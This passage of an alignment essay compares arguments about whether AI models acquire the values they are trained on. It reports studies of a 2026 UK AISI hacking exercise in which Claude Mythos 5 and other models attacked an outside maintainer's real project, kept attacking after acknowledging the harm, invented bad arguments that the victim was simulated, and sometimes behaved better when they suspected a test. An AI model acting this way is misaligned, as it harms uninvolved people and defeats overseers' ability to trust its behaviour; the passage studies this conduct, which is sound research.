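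Carlsmith's supporters could answer that when the reward doesn't determine which goal a model learns, training will probably settle on a simple one, and honesty is a simple idea for a model that has read so much about it. This may not be enough because, as a commenter on Barnett's post explains, a better model of the world makes every concept in it easier to use as a goal, including the ones nobody wants. The result therefore depends on how simple honesty is compared with its rivals.

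For example, suppose that a goal becomes half as likely to emerge from training with each extra bit needed to specify it. In a crude model, honesty might take 1,000 bits to specify and pleasing the inspectors 998. In a much better model, they might take 10 and 8. Honesty is now a hundred times shorter to specify, but pleasing the inspectors is still four times as likely to emerge. These numbers are invented, and honesty could just as well be the shorter of the two. The early-concepts argument makes it more plausible that developers *can* train for honesty, but they would need cases in which honesty and rival goals lead to different behaviour to know whether they have succeeded.

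Yudkowsky and Soares give the opposing case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They argue that developers don't get the motives they train for, only motives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour during training. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but with modern technology the same taste leads people to sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Someone watching our ancestors eat fruit would have struggled to predict this. Similarly, a machine's motives could look just like kindness until it had enough power to satisfy them in ways that were impossible during training.

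They also deny that learning to write like kind people makes a machine kind, any more than learning to play drunks makes an actor drunk. This is a fair warning about pretraining, but post-training rewards a model for how it behaves towards users, which is closer to how people acquire habits. The supplement discusses chatbots that encouraged vulnerable users' delusions, even though the same models could identify this as harmful when asked in general terms. In those cases, the models' knowledge of what would hurt people did not control what they did.

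The two sides also disagree about how closely a machine's motives have to match human ones. Carlsmith agrees that if people hand the future to a machine that pursues some long-term goal as hard as it can, even a small flaw in the goal could be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim instead for machines that follow instructions safely. Most importantly, such a machine has to turn down opportunities to go rogue, and he thinks its motives for doing so can work even if they are imperfect. The factory machine's idea of honesty might differ from ours in strange cases, but the owners would be fairly safe if it still refused to hide hollow units or resist being switched off.

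Yudkowsky agrees that safety depends on qualities such as accepting correction and having little unintended impact on the world. He doubts that pretraining provides them, because people don't have these values in the form a machine would need. A commenter replies that people do write about them, often in plain words such as "keep doing what these people say". The commenter seems right about the concepts, but a motive that works in ordinary conversations may fail when a machine has a strong reason to continue, which is when accepting correction matters most.

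### A model that attacked a real target

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of this kind in a hacking exercise it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

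Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the attack from just before its decisive step, with a simulator in place of the real internet. On a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or stopped it to ask about the attack.

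With about four added facts, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it returned to the task, it went on attacking just as often. Even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This is good evidence against the simple argument that understanding leads to obedience. The model could infer from a set of facts that its plan would hurt someone, which is part of understanding harm in the sense used here, but the conclusion made no measurable difference to what it did. The result also poses a difficulty for Loosemore's view. Mythos 5 is a neural network and doesn't pursue a goal written as an explicit formula, yet 16 pieces of relevant context didn't change what it did. A direct prohibition usually stopped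 it, though, so it wasn't completely insensitive to context.

But Mythos 5 differed somewhat from Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and calmly does something else. The model often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human maintainer who used an assistant would have left the same file, so it was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that it arose because training favoured finishing the task, but they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

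A machine indifferent to harm would have had no obvious need for such arguments. Perhaps Mythos 5 had some aversion to hurting people, but a stronger tendency to finish its task led it to explain the harm away, as a manager might persuade himself that a noisy press can't be damaging anyone's hearing. Or it may only have learned to write the kind of justifications people write. Its behaviour is compatible with both explanations. In many of the attacking runs it did not mention the possibility of real harm, which fits a third explanation, that it had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while working on its task.

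Other models shared this problem with Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

In a larger experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to attack an outsider.

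| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than its older one. Anthropic may have taught its later models to act on what they understood, but those models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that refrains only because it thinks it is being watched may attack when it thinks it isn't. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how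 much from recognising the test. Recognising a test doesn't show that a model would behave badly elsewhere, since a well-behaved model could notice one too.

The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought there was nobody to hurt, but attacking still broke the rules of the exercise.

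A low rate of attack can be misleading as well. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, their reasoning was mainly that the attack would be difficult to carry out. The other five mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but this is little evidence that concern for the victim stopped it, and it might have attacked if that had been easier. Better evidence would come from ordinary work in which a harmful shortcut was easy to take and the model had no reason to suspect a test. Researchers would have to block the harm without revealing the test, which becomes more difficult as models get better at noticing staged situations.
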